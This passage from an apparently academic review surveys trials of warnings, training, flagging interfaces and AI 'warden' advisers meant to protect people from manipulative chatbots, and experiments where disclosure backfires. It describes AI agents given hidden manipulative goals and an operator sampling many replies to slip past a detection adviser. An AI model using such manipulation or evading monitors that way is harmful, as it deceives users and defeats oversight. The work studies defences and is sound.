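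People may even resist less when they believe they are talking to an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments, published with S. Jung, in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who believed their partner was an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

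Tomaino attributes this to a common belief that arguing with an AI is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. He reports no sample sizes or effect sizes, so his account supports the direction of the effect but not its importance.

Another set of experiments found no such difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language, which might mean that they put in less effort, but their beliefs moved just as far. Perhaps people defend a conspiracy theory equally hard against a person or an AI, but feel less need to defend a preference for morning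 exercise when an AI challenges it.

If Tomaino is right, people stop arguing with a chatbot because they can't win. But the main benefit of arguing is that it reminds them of their own reasons for disagreeing, even though it is unlikely to change the chatbot's instructions. The studies of forewarning found the strongest resistance among people who had cause to recall their own reasons.

### Flattery

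The experiments on forewarning and on political chatbots all used messages that mostly argued against the participant's view. An AI companion built to keep users talking is more likely to agree with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings against this kind of influence in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants described a real conflict with another person to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

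A banner stayed above the chat throughout, except in a control group, which saw none. One version said the chatbot was an AI. A second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made people less inclined to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not significantly change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

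These people were discussing their own quarrels, so they presumably cared about the topic, and the older experiments found strong resistance only when people cared. The results may differ because a warning prompts people to defend their own view, which flattery already supports, so resisting flattery means arguing against themselves. Wood and Quinn found four studies that warned people about a message more extreme than their own position but on the same side. The warning had no significant effect on their opinions while they waited for the message.

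The warnings also did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the flattery works through this feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery changed people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere. Carrella and colleagues similarly note that people keep relying on false information after accepting a correction, and that readers pick up false facts from fiction despite a warning that it may contain errors.

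The trial does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the results excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The two fuller warnings did not meet that standard for people's belief that they were in the right, because the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The effects on trust were about that size, so the contrast between lower trust and unchanged judgement is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The trial also can't show what share of the flattery's effect a warning removed, because all four groups talked to the same flattering chatbot and none talked to a neutral one.

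### Influence that remains after a warning

At best, warnings about persuasive chatbots have reduced their effect by about half in a single session. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, people who had read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, still moved 6.3 points towards its position. The warning didn't make them leave early either, as they wrote slightly more messages than the unwarned group after the two exchanges that the study required. Outside a study, some people would presumably not start the conversation, which would protect them completely, but the trial could not measure this.

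None of these trials tested a warning against a persuader that adapted to it. The ads had fixed texts, and Orchinik and Rand's chatbot followed the same instructions whether or not the participant had read a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not tell their chatbot which notice a participant had seen, so it could respond to the warning only if the participant mentioned it. This made the comparison clean, but a commercial operator would know which warning it had displayed and could adapt its chatbot's replies.

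In the older experiments, a warning had little effect when people were distracted or when the topic seemed unimportant. An operator that had to display a warning could therefore follow it with a quiz or a funny video, then start with a topic that seemed trivial. A model of the individual user would help it choose the distraction and when to use it. None of the trials tested this.

A warning also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they had designed the experiment. They point out that a company could mislead people about its purpose, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The general paragraph that Orchinik and Rand used avoids part of this problem, because a school or a newspaper could publish it without the company's cooperation. It seems to have worked about as well as telling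 people which side the chatbot was on.

Warnings may protect people less when they are repeated, because someone who sees the same banner every night may stop reading it. The experiments that Wood and Quinn pooled delivered the message within 15 minutes of the warning, and each chatbot trial covered a single conversation, so neither tested this.

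## Trials of training and of assistants that flag manipulation

A one-off warning tells people that influence is coming, but they still have to spot it themselves. Training is meant to make them better at spotting it, and a software assistant can spot it for them during the conversation.

### Recognising ads aimed at oneself

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested a form of boosting, training that gives people a skill. In their first experiment, 284 British women aged 18 to 40 looked at ten ads for beauty products. Five targeted extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five targeted introverts. The women had to say whether each ad was aimed at someone with their personality.

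Before seeing the ads, half the women answered eight questions about their extraversion and learned how they ranked among 100 random people. The other half did the same for how readily they take to technology. The second experiment, with 544 participants, left out this feedback. Some participants answered a questionnaire, and others only read a short description of extraversion or the technology trait. The table shows the percentage of ads people judged correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

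| Before judging the ads | Extraversion | Attitude to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and feedback | 90% | 64% |
| Questionnaire without feedback | 83% | 67% |
| Description only | 72% | 70% |

Reading about extraversion made no detectable difference. People improved only when they had to think about how extraverted they were themselves.

The 90% partly reflects how the experiment worked. The feedback classified each woman as an extravert or an introvert, and the researchers scored her answers by that classification. A woman near the middle of the scale might reasonably have considered herself neither. Once told she was an extravert, she only had to judge whether an ad looked sociable. In the second experiment, the questionnaire alone did not help moderately extraverted people, which fits this explanation.

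Neither experiment measured whether people who recognised a targeted ad were less persuaded by it, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues leave that question to later research. The trials by Carrella and colleagues give some reason to doubt that recognition helps much. Their pop-up identified the matching ads, so people didn't have to detect them, but the ads kept most of their advantage.

The instructions also told everyone that the ads targeted different personality types, which an ordinary advertiser would not disclose. Still, this training doesn't need an advertiser's cooperation. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that it could even be a checklist on a printed flyer, although it would have to cover the most relevant traits. But a chatbot user could not learn from a personality questionnaire that she stays up late when the conversation turns to her sister.

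### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. About half of their 274 American participants spent roughly 15 minutes on a tutorial in which they played a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers, and then chose whichever of two acceptable answers a scoring system rated higher. The exercises included producing persuasive messages about losing weight and seeing how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. The other participants watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

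Each participant then talked to one of three randomly assigned agents, all of which tailored their messages to the participant's demographics. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York while promoting particular hotels as "featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money.

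The odds of doing what the agent wanted were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so the probability was less than 42% lower. If half of the video group had complied, for example, 37% of the tutorial group would have. The confidence interval runs from a 65% to a 4% reduction in odds (p = 0.045), so it only just excludes no effect.

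In this trial, compliance fell in all three scenarios, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance. A more discerning person would refuse the agent that gave no reason for wanting money but be as willing as before to give to charity.

They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity (an average of $72, versus $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43, versus $61). But the tutorial may have changed which people agreed to pay, so the two groups of payers are not strictly comparable. The money was also imaginary, which makes it easy to be generous. The evidence for discernment is therefore weaker than the evidence for resistance.

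It is unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI knowledge, but people with higher ratings were no less likely to comply. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The tutorial may have acted as a forewarning, because it showed people how a model persuades and the history video presumably did not. A comparison group that watched a video about persuasion would help test this.

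### An interface that reveals the hidden aim

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested help that appears during a conversation. Their 488 American participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were. Each then chose a topic from the statements they believed least and were least sure about, and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

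For 238 participants, the DISARM interface became active after the chatbot's third reply. They saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the interface. From then on, a tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic and identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If participants clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary, designed like a nutrition label, of the tactics used so far. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without this help.

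People's belief in the harmful statement rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. The difference of 12 points is 78% of the rise without DISARM. An estimate of the difference that allows for variation between topics has a confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3 points. People's confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups.

No group talked to an honest chatbot, so the 78% may not be the share of the manipulation that DISARM prevented. People had chosen from the statements they rated lowest, so part of the rise in both groups' ratings may be the same drift towards milder answers that could have affected Orchinik and Rand's trial. If so, the true reduction would be larger than 78%. But a wish to please the researchers could also have exaggerated the reduction.

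Before each reply, the chatbot made a plan that specified at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM's interface took its tags from this plan, so it did not have to detect the manipulation. Smith and colleagues call this an "oracle" design and used it to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. Someone using a commercial chatbot would not have access to such a plan.

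The researchers had also tried to detect tactics and aims from the text alone. Two of them and a language model each labelled the same 100 replies. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, and between 0.01 and 0.11 when the model was compared with them. The model agreed with the researchers too rarely to serve as a detector. The disagreement between the researchers is a deeper problem, because it is hard to say what a correct detector would report if two people who have studied the same list of tactics often disagree about a reply.

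The trial is therefore good evidence about what people do with accurate information, but provides little evidence about whether a helper could obtain it. The closest comparison is the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which reading the chatbot's real instructions halved the shift in opinion. DISARM's larger effect might come from the repeated tags, the explanations, or the different topics and chatbot. Smith and colleagues tested all the parts of the interface together, so their results don't show which ones mattered.

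### How people replied to the chatbot

Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 messages sent by DISARM users into 16 strategies, in five groups. The last column of the table shows how the share of a person's messages in each group correlated with her change in belief. A positive number means people who replied this way more often tended to move further towards the harmful belief.

| Type of reply | Share of messages | Correlation with change in belief |
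|---|---|---|
| Continuing without resistance | 40.5% | +0.28 |
| Disputing the advice | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot or refusing a suggestion | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressing disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenging the chatbot's motives | 4.6% | −0.08 (could be chance) |

The interface showed people what the chatbot was trying to do, but they seldom confronted it about this. They disputed its advice about six times as often, for example by saying that it didn't fit their own circumstances (12% of messages). They asked for the other side of the question in 5.5% of messages and for evidence in only 1.1%. Direct orders to stop manipulating were the rarest strategy, with eight in the whole trial. Similarly, in the older studies of forewarning, people seemed to resist by thinking of objections to the message.

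The correlations don't show that arguing protected anyone, since people who were hard to persuade may have argued more. The share of unresisting replies is also less discouraging than it looks, because many of them may have come before the notice appeared, when people had no reason to resist. Each person sent about eight messages on average, the first three of them before the notice.

DISARM lowered people's belief in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the trial can't show whether the tags would have persuaded people to end the conversation. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which keeps people talking to a manipulative chatbot because they feel safe.

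### An adviser that sees only the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a helper that didn't know the AI agent's hidden goal. Each of the 120 participants discussed four decisions with AI agents: which job candidate to hire, which business plan to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the conversations, chosen at random, the agent had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. In the other two, it gave honest help.

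In half of the conditions, a second language model, the warden, read the conversation and could send the participant private notes. Each note contained a risk rating of medium or high, an explanation of the concern in two or three sentences and a suggestion for what to do. The warden was a weaker model than the agent and couldn't block messages or see the agent's private reasoning.

Manipulative agents got the decision they wanted in 65.4% of cases without the warden and 30.4% with it. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access, 38 for the board presentation and 19 for hiring, though the hiring result could be due to chance. In some of the remaining 30.4% of cases, people might have made the same choice without any influence, but the number is unknown because no group made the decisions without an AI agent.

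The warden also made people less likely to take good advice. When the agent was honest, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with the warden than without it. In the hiring conversations, the warden often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment conversations, it encouraged some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated honest advice about average returns as possible manipulation.

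Whether the warden helps overall therefore depends on how often a person meets a manipulative agent. Let m be the share of her conversations in which the agent is manipulative. If each mistake costs her the same, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when:

35.0m > 8.6(1 − m)

This is true if m is more than about 20%. It was 50% in the trial, but it is probably much lower for someone who mostly asks an assistant about recipes. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as rejecting a piece of good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. Some of the false alarms did little harm. When the warden flagged a reasonable request for a folder, people usually offered specific files instead, so the honest assistant could still do its work.

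The warden reduced bad influence about four times as much as good, which suggests that people were more discerning with it than after the role-play tutorial. But the warden's notes may not explain all of this difference. The honest agents were recommending options that the available facts supported, so a person who became generally suspicious and rechecked the facts would also reject more bad advice than good. Wachowiak and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people responded to the warden's presence, its alerts or its specific advice. Testing a version that sent alerts at random would help to separate these effects.

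Each participant also had one conversation in which the manipulative agent knew their personality scores and their answers to questions about programming, investing and chatbots. This information made no significant difference to the agent's success. The estimated effect ranged from 19 points lower in the hiring scenario to 20 points higher in the board presentation, so the trial was too small to show whether the information helps. The trial also didn't test whether the warden protects people less well against an agent that knows them.

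### A button for checking facts

A helper can also wait until someone asks. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use an AI assistant that gave them false information. Digital Trends reports that it posed as a health assistant and claimed, for example, that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants had no way to check the claims. Others saw a verification button, had to use it, or could choose whether to use it.

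Seeing the button had almost no effect, according to Digital Trends, but people who used it found the assistant's information less credible. Exactly half of those given a choice used it. They may already have been more sceptical than those who didn't, so the group that had to use the button provides better evidence that checking works. If checking lowers belief in a false claim by 20 points, and half of the people who can check do so, the average reduction is only 10 points.

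Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were more likely to verify an AI search result when they already doubted it. Those who don't check may therefore be the ones who most need to. Reminders did not make people more likely to verify results, and could even make them less critical. Perhaps some people take a reminder as a sign that the service is careful with facts.

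Checking facts also protects people only against false claims, such as the one about ginger. An agent can still mislead someone with carefully selected true facts, and a question about a user's sister contains no claim to check.

### What a helper needs to know about the user

DISARM alerted people to an influence and its direction, which covers two of the requirements in Wilson and Brekke's account of correction. The warden was meant to do the same, and it also suggested what to do. Neither could make people want to resist, but most people presumably don't want bad financial advice or a stranger in their files. DISARM could tag flattery as a tactic, but neither trial tested help against a companion's affection, which people might not want help resisting.

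Influence tailored to an individual is also harder for a helper to recognise. When a chatbot asks at bedtime whether the user's sister ever called back, the question looks like ordinary kindness. To detect a problem, the helper would need evidence that the user wanted to sleep, that this subject had kept her talking before, and that the chatbot had a record of this. It would need its own model of her, built from months of her conversations. Without one, it would either miss the problem or treat every friendly question as suspect.

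Such a model would be as useful to a manipulator as the chatbot's own. The helper's maker could sell it, lose it in a security breach or use it to influence her. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a helper could run on the user's own device, which would make a sale or breach less likely. This would do less to prevent the maker from influencing her if the maker still controlled the helper's instructions and updates.

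People also have to trust an assistant before it can protect them, and this trust gives it influence. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, even though some of its warnings were wrong. They had no easy way to tell which ones. A dishonest assistant could deliberately lead people away from the best investment, since even a well-meaning one can do so by mistake.

So it matters who supplies the helper. An interface like DISARM needs the chatbot's operator to reveal the chatbot's plans, so it depends on the honesty of the party it is meant to protect against. An independent adviser avoids this problem but has to work from the conversation alone. In the warden trial, both the adviser and the agents it watched were versions of Google's Gemini. This did no obvious harm, because the researchers had put the hidden goals in the agents' instructions. But if a bias came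 from training that both models shared, the adviser might not recognise it.

### Influencers that could practise against the helper

None of these trials followed people over weeks of use. Fan and colleagues tested people soon after the tutorial, and the DISARM and warden trials each lasted a single session. With longer use, people might get better at recognising tactics, or they might stop reading the tags.

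None of the trials tested an influencer that adapted to the defence either. DISARM's chatbot changed tactics and backed off when people resisted, but did so with or without the tags. The warden's notes were private, so the manipulative agents could respond only to what participants wrote.

A commercial operator could do more. Wachowiak and colleagues built their warden from an ordinary, publicly available model, and an operator could run a copy of such an adviser on its own chatbot's replies before sending them. Suppose the adviser flags 70% of manipulative replies, and the operator generates 12 versions of each reply. If the adviser judges each version independently, the chance that at least one escapes is:

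1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 98.6%

In practice, the adviser would tend to flag or miss similar versions together, so the chance of at least one getting through would be lower. The versions that got through might also be less persuasive, so the adviser would still give some protection even without sending a warning. A trial could measure this protection by giving the manipulative agent a copy of the adviser to practise on.

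## Experiments in which awareness gave the influencer a new hold

A persuader that practises on a copy of someone's adviser is trying to get around that person's defence. It would do better if it could use the defence to influence her. Suppose a chatbot keeps a user talking for 20 minutes after she has said good night by asking about her sister. The operator then adds a notice that the app may try to prolong conversations. If she still stays 20 minutes, awareness hasn't helped her. If she stays 25, perhaps because the notice makes the app seem honest, awareness has made things worse. If the operator added the notice because it knew from its tests that she would stay 25, it has deliberately used her awareness to keep her talking.

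The claim that awareness fails to help needs different evidence from the claim that it gives the influencer a new hold. Several trials of warnings support only the first claim. For example, people who read that a chatbot might flatter them trusted it less but were about as sure as before that they had been in the right.

Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes another such failure, in an experiment he ran with Don Moore. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. The students first had to say whether the true figure was above or below a suggested one, which was 50% too high for some and 50% too low for others. Some read that the source of the suggestion wanted their answers to be too high, others that the source wanted them too low, others that the number was random, and others that someone might have been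 trying to influence them one way or the other.

Accurate answers improved the students' chances of winning $100, but the suggestions still shifted their answers strongly up or down, and the type of warning made no significant difference. Every student received some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions would have shifted answers without one.

### Advisers who disclosed their interest and exaggerated more

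The best-known evidence that awareness can make things worse comes from research on conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains from a choice that is bad for the client. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published the main experiment in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and the dissertation describes it in detail. The 147 student participants acted as either advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. They earned more money for more accurate guesses.

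Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
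| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators relied on the advice less, but not by enough to offset this. The advisers' suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by just under $2.50, an increase that could be due to chance.

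The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. This was luck, because people tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice happened to push the average back up. The size of the error still rose because individual guesses were further off, some too high and some too low.

Cain avoided this problem in a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed a conflict $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but the effects on earnings were similar to those in the first study.

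Cain and colleagues give two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, like the seller who claims 111 so that buyers will believe 100. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A system trained to lengthen conversations could learn to exaggerate strategically without anyone intending it. Moral licensing is more likely to affect the people who write the system's instructions, who may feel freer to approve a manipulative farewell once the app carries a notice.

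*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments by other researchers in which disclosure reduced advisers' bias rather than increasing it. In one, advisers could build a reputation and clients received feedback on earlier advice. In another, clients could have bad advisers punished. In a third, advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first.

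Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. For instance, advisers in the reputation experiment knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it, so the feedback exposed them as liars. Cain is defending his own result, but the objection seems right for companion apps, whose friendly questions make no claims that users could check. Competition from a rival app may be a user's best protection. Deck and Tracy, who also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

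### Advice that people distrusted and followed

In the coin-jar experiment, most of the harm came from how the advisers responded to the disclosure. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that the recipients' own reaction to a disclosure can also harm them. Participants were paired with strangers, and one person in each pair, the chooser, had to roll either die A or die B to win a prize. Die A had the better prizes, which 98% of people in a pilot test preferred. The adviser had already written a recommendation and now stood watching. In most pairs, the adviser would win something only if the chooser took B.

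Some of these advisers had to write on the form that they would get their own die roll if the chooser picked B and nothing if the chooser picked A. The choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they learned nothing new from the disclosure about which die was better. The table shows how many choosers took the worse die in four of the six experiments.

| Situation | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it |
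|---|---|---|
| Choice in front of the adviser | 42% | 76% |
| The same, with larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| The same, with one prize known only to the adviser | 55% | 82% |
| Choice after the adviser has left | 12% | 42% |
| Choice in front of the adviser, then a chance to change it in private | 21% | 41% |

After a disclosure, choosers trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because "I gain if you pick B" sounds like a request for a favour. Generosity is a less likely explanation, since choosers in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice after a disclosure. Many also reversed their choice when they could. In the last row of the table, 71% chose B while the adviser was watching, but only 41% still wanted it after the adviser had gone.

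The remaining two experiments varied who made the disclosure. When it came from the researchers instead of the adviser, the share choosing B fell from 75% to 53%. In a larger version, 77% chose B after the adviser's own disclosure, 60% after a note from the researchers that the adviser knew about, and 43% after a note that the adviser didn't know about. In the first experiment, 42% chose B without any disclosure, so a private warning from a third party seems to have avoided the harm of the adviser's disclosure but not to have helped people choose better than no warning. This comparison is rough because neither of the later experiments included a group without a disclosure.

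These experiments give only weak support to the idea that disclosure makes advisers more biased. In the first one, 88% of advisers who disclosed their conflict recommended the worse die, compared with 77% of those who didn't. That difference could be due to chance. In the experiment on private choices, advisers who disclosed recommended the worse die slightly less often. But advisers in these experiments could only recommend one die or the other, while those in the coin-jar experiment could exaggerate as much as they liked.

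### Refusing as an accusation

People may also follow advice they distrust because refusing it would look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) reports a test of this on 253 ferry passengers who had earned $5 for a short survey. They could take the cash or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, and $4.72 on average. An actor playing the interviewer recommended the lottery and received 50 cents whenever somebody chose it.

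Without any advice, 8% chose the lottery. With the recommendation alone, 20% did, and when the actor first mentioned his bonus, 42% did. Another group heard him say that the lottery carried some risk, and 17% of them chose it. This group was meant to rule out longer conversation as the explanation, but a remark about risk might itself put people off a lottery. The actor also knew what he was disclosing and may have behaved a little differently. Choosing the lottery cost people only 28 cents on average, so they could avoid an awkward moment for very little money.

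In three experiments with imaginary medical appointments, disclosure also made people worry that the doctor would take a refusal as distrust. But it left their willingness to follow the advice unchanged in one experiment and reduced it in the other two. *Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that people underestimate how hard it is to refuse someone face to face. The results also fit the simpler conclusion that disclosure backfires mainly when the adviser is present and otherwise works as intended.

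If so, a written exchange with a chatbot may be safer than a conversation with a person. A user who rejects an investment tip from software has nobody to offend. A companion chatbot that has been her friend for a year is more like the man on the ferry, especially if it tells her it gets lonely. It would then matter whether a warning came from the companion or from another source. The interface that tagged manipulative replies and the warden that sent private notes both kept the warning separate from the chatbot's messages, and people in those trials resisted more.

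Disclosing a conflict of interest can also help an influencer by making it seem knowledgeable. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers deliberated about the disclosure. This fits older research on forewarning, in which warnings did little to help distracted people resist persuasion.

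### Feeling in control of one's data

A person who worries about what a system knows may relax once she has some control over it. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, tested whether this leads people to reveal more. They invited 132 students to fill in a profile for a new campus networking site. The survey had 40 questions, some intrusive, and the students could skip any question. Half the students read that the site would definitely publish their profile. The rest read that it would publish a random half of the profiles.

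Random selection halved the chance that anyone would see a given answer from the second group, so that group had less to fear. But its members also had less control over what would happen, and they answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. They might have answered fewer because they cared less about a profile that nobody might see. To check this, Brandimarte and colleagues counted the words in answers to open questions about courses, which take effort to answer but reveal little. They found no significant difference between the groups.

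In a second study, with 200 students, some read that staff as well as students could see the site. This made students whose profiles might or might not be published clearly more guarded about intrusive questions. Students who knew their profiles would be published hardly changed their answers, which suggests that feeling in control distracted them from who would be reading.

Both studies reduced people's control, so they show more directly that uncertainty makes people cautious than that a new privacy setting makes them careless. A third study increased control, and Brandimarte and colleagues report an effect in the same direction. These studies don't strictly concern awareness of influence, but they show how an operator could gain a hold from a protective measure, because people who control what they release still don't control what the operator does with it.

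In *Gone in 15 Seconds*, Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) warn that privacy controls may encourage riskier disclosure by easing people's concerns. For example, a companion app could let a user choose which topics it may remember. If that choice reassures her enough that she talks more freely about her sister, the app's model of her improves. The paper also warns that simple framing or misdirection can cancel the effect of a privacy notice. A limit on what the operator may infer or use would not depend on how the user feels about her settings.

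### Using awareness on purpose

In the dice experiments, the advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest did so because the researchers told them to. Their answers afterwards suggest that a person could learn to use disclosure as a tactic. In the experiment with larger prizes, advisers who had disclosed rated the pressure they believed their partners felt to help them at 3.7 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 among other advisers. They had noticed the effect after a single conversation. An operator that tried the same admission on thousands of users could measure it.

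A simpler tactic, which persuasion researchers call the "but you are free" technique, is to remind people that they can refuse. For example, someone asks a stranger for a small donation and adds that the stranger is free to say no. The reminder is supposed to make the request feel less like pressure, which gives the stranger less reason to resist it.

Even if the reminder works, it is an imperfect example of awareness giving the influencer a hold, because it makes people aware of their options but not of the requester's aim or method. A chatbot that writes "you can leave whenever you like" might keep a user longer without revealing either. To test awareness, a trial would have to compare that sentence with an admission that the operator earns more when the user stays.

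An influencer could also exploit reactance by recommending the opposite of what it wants, but this works only if it knows who will rebel. Suppose a chatbot wants users to keep chatting, and each of 100 users has a 40% chance of staying after it says a plain good night. If it tells them to go to bed instead, the chance rises to 60% for 30 contrary users and falls to 20% for the other 70. Telling everyone to go to bed would keep 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 32 users, fewer than the 40 who would have stayed after a plain good night. Telling only the contrary users would keep 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46.

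Such users may be rare, however, since Wood and Quinn found little evidence that reactance explained why warned people resisted. A user who rebels would also be predictable only if she behaved the same way every night, and she could stop once she noticed the pattern.

Resistance can itself be what an operator wants, even if it doesn't lead the person to make the opposite choice. De Freitas and colleagues found that anger at a manipulative farewell could keep users of companion apps replying. Someone who sends five messages explaining why the app has no right to make her feel guilty is defending herself, but she is also still using the app.

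### Distrust that falls on honest sources

Suspicion can help an influencer even when a person is suspicious of everyone, including the influencer. Suppose a woman trusts her sister at 80 out of 100 and an app at 60. The app tells her that her sister is manipulating her. Her trust in her sister falls by 30 points to 50, and because she is now warier in general, her trust in the app falls by 5 to 55. She now trusts the app more than her sister.

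One of the medical experiments in *Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that a critic could damage trust in an honest adviser by pointing out a minor interest, which nearly every adviser has. A doctor recommended that a patient join a clinical trial, and nothing in the scenario showed that this was bad advice. When he added that he was on the research team and needed more participants in order to publish, trust fell from 3.63 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. When he said that it would help his career tremendously and that the study was only a few patients short, trust fell to 3.17, which was not significantly lower than 3.24. Other people had rated the two conflicts similarly, at 5.5 and 5.9 out of 7, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the size of a conflict matters.

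The critic can be an outsider. In another of these experiments, a notice from the clinic's director lowered trust in the doctor at least as much as the doctor's own admission did, and made people less willing to follow the doctor's advice. Outside disclosure also relieved the pressure on choosers in the dice experiments, so the feature that makes a third-party warning protective also makes it useful for discrediting someone.

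Claiming to have no interest has the opposite effect. Trust rose to 3.86 when the doctor said he had nothing to gain from the trial, although people were no more likely to follow his advice. An influencer that accused others of manipulation and denied any interest of its own could presumably benefit from both effects.

How far suspicion spreads seems to depend on the warning. Orchinik and Rand's paragraph about chatbots reduced persuasion while leaving trust in AI almost unchanged. That is encouraging, but people could keep trusting AI and still believe fewer true statements. In the warden trial, which measured decisions, the private notes made people reject some good advice along with the bad, even though the notes were meant to be accurate. An influencer that wanted to discredit an honest source would warn people against good advice, and the trial did not measure how well this would work.

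An experiment on whether an AI persuader can exploit a warning would need to vary separately whether the person is warned and whether the persuader is told about the warning. Suppose a chatbot moves unwarned people by 10 points and warned people by 6. If it moves warned people by 8 when it is told about the warning, it has recovered half of the influence it lost, but the warning still protects people to some extent. Awareness has given the chatbot a new hold only if it moves warned people by more than 10.

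The coin-jar experiment made the equivalent comparison for human advisers. Estimators who were told about their adviser's conflict of interest, with the adviser's knowledge, did worse than those who were not told. The chatbot trials by Orchinik and Rand and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not make this comparison for AI. A further group could talk to a chatbot that openly admits it is trying to persuade them, to test whether its admission creates the same sense of obligation as that of the man on the ferry.

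## Surveys and case reports on how people judge their own susceptibility

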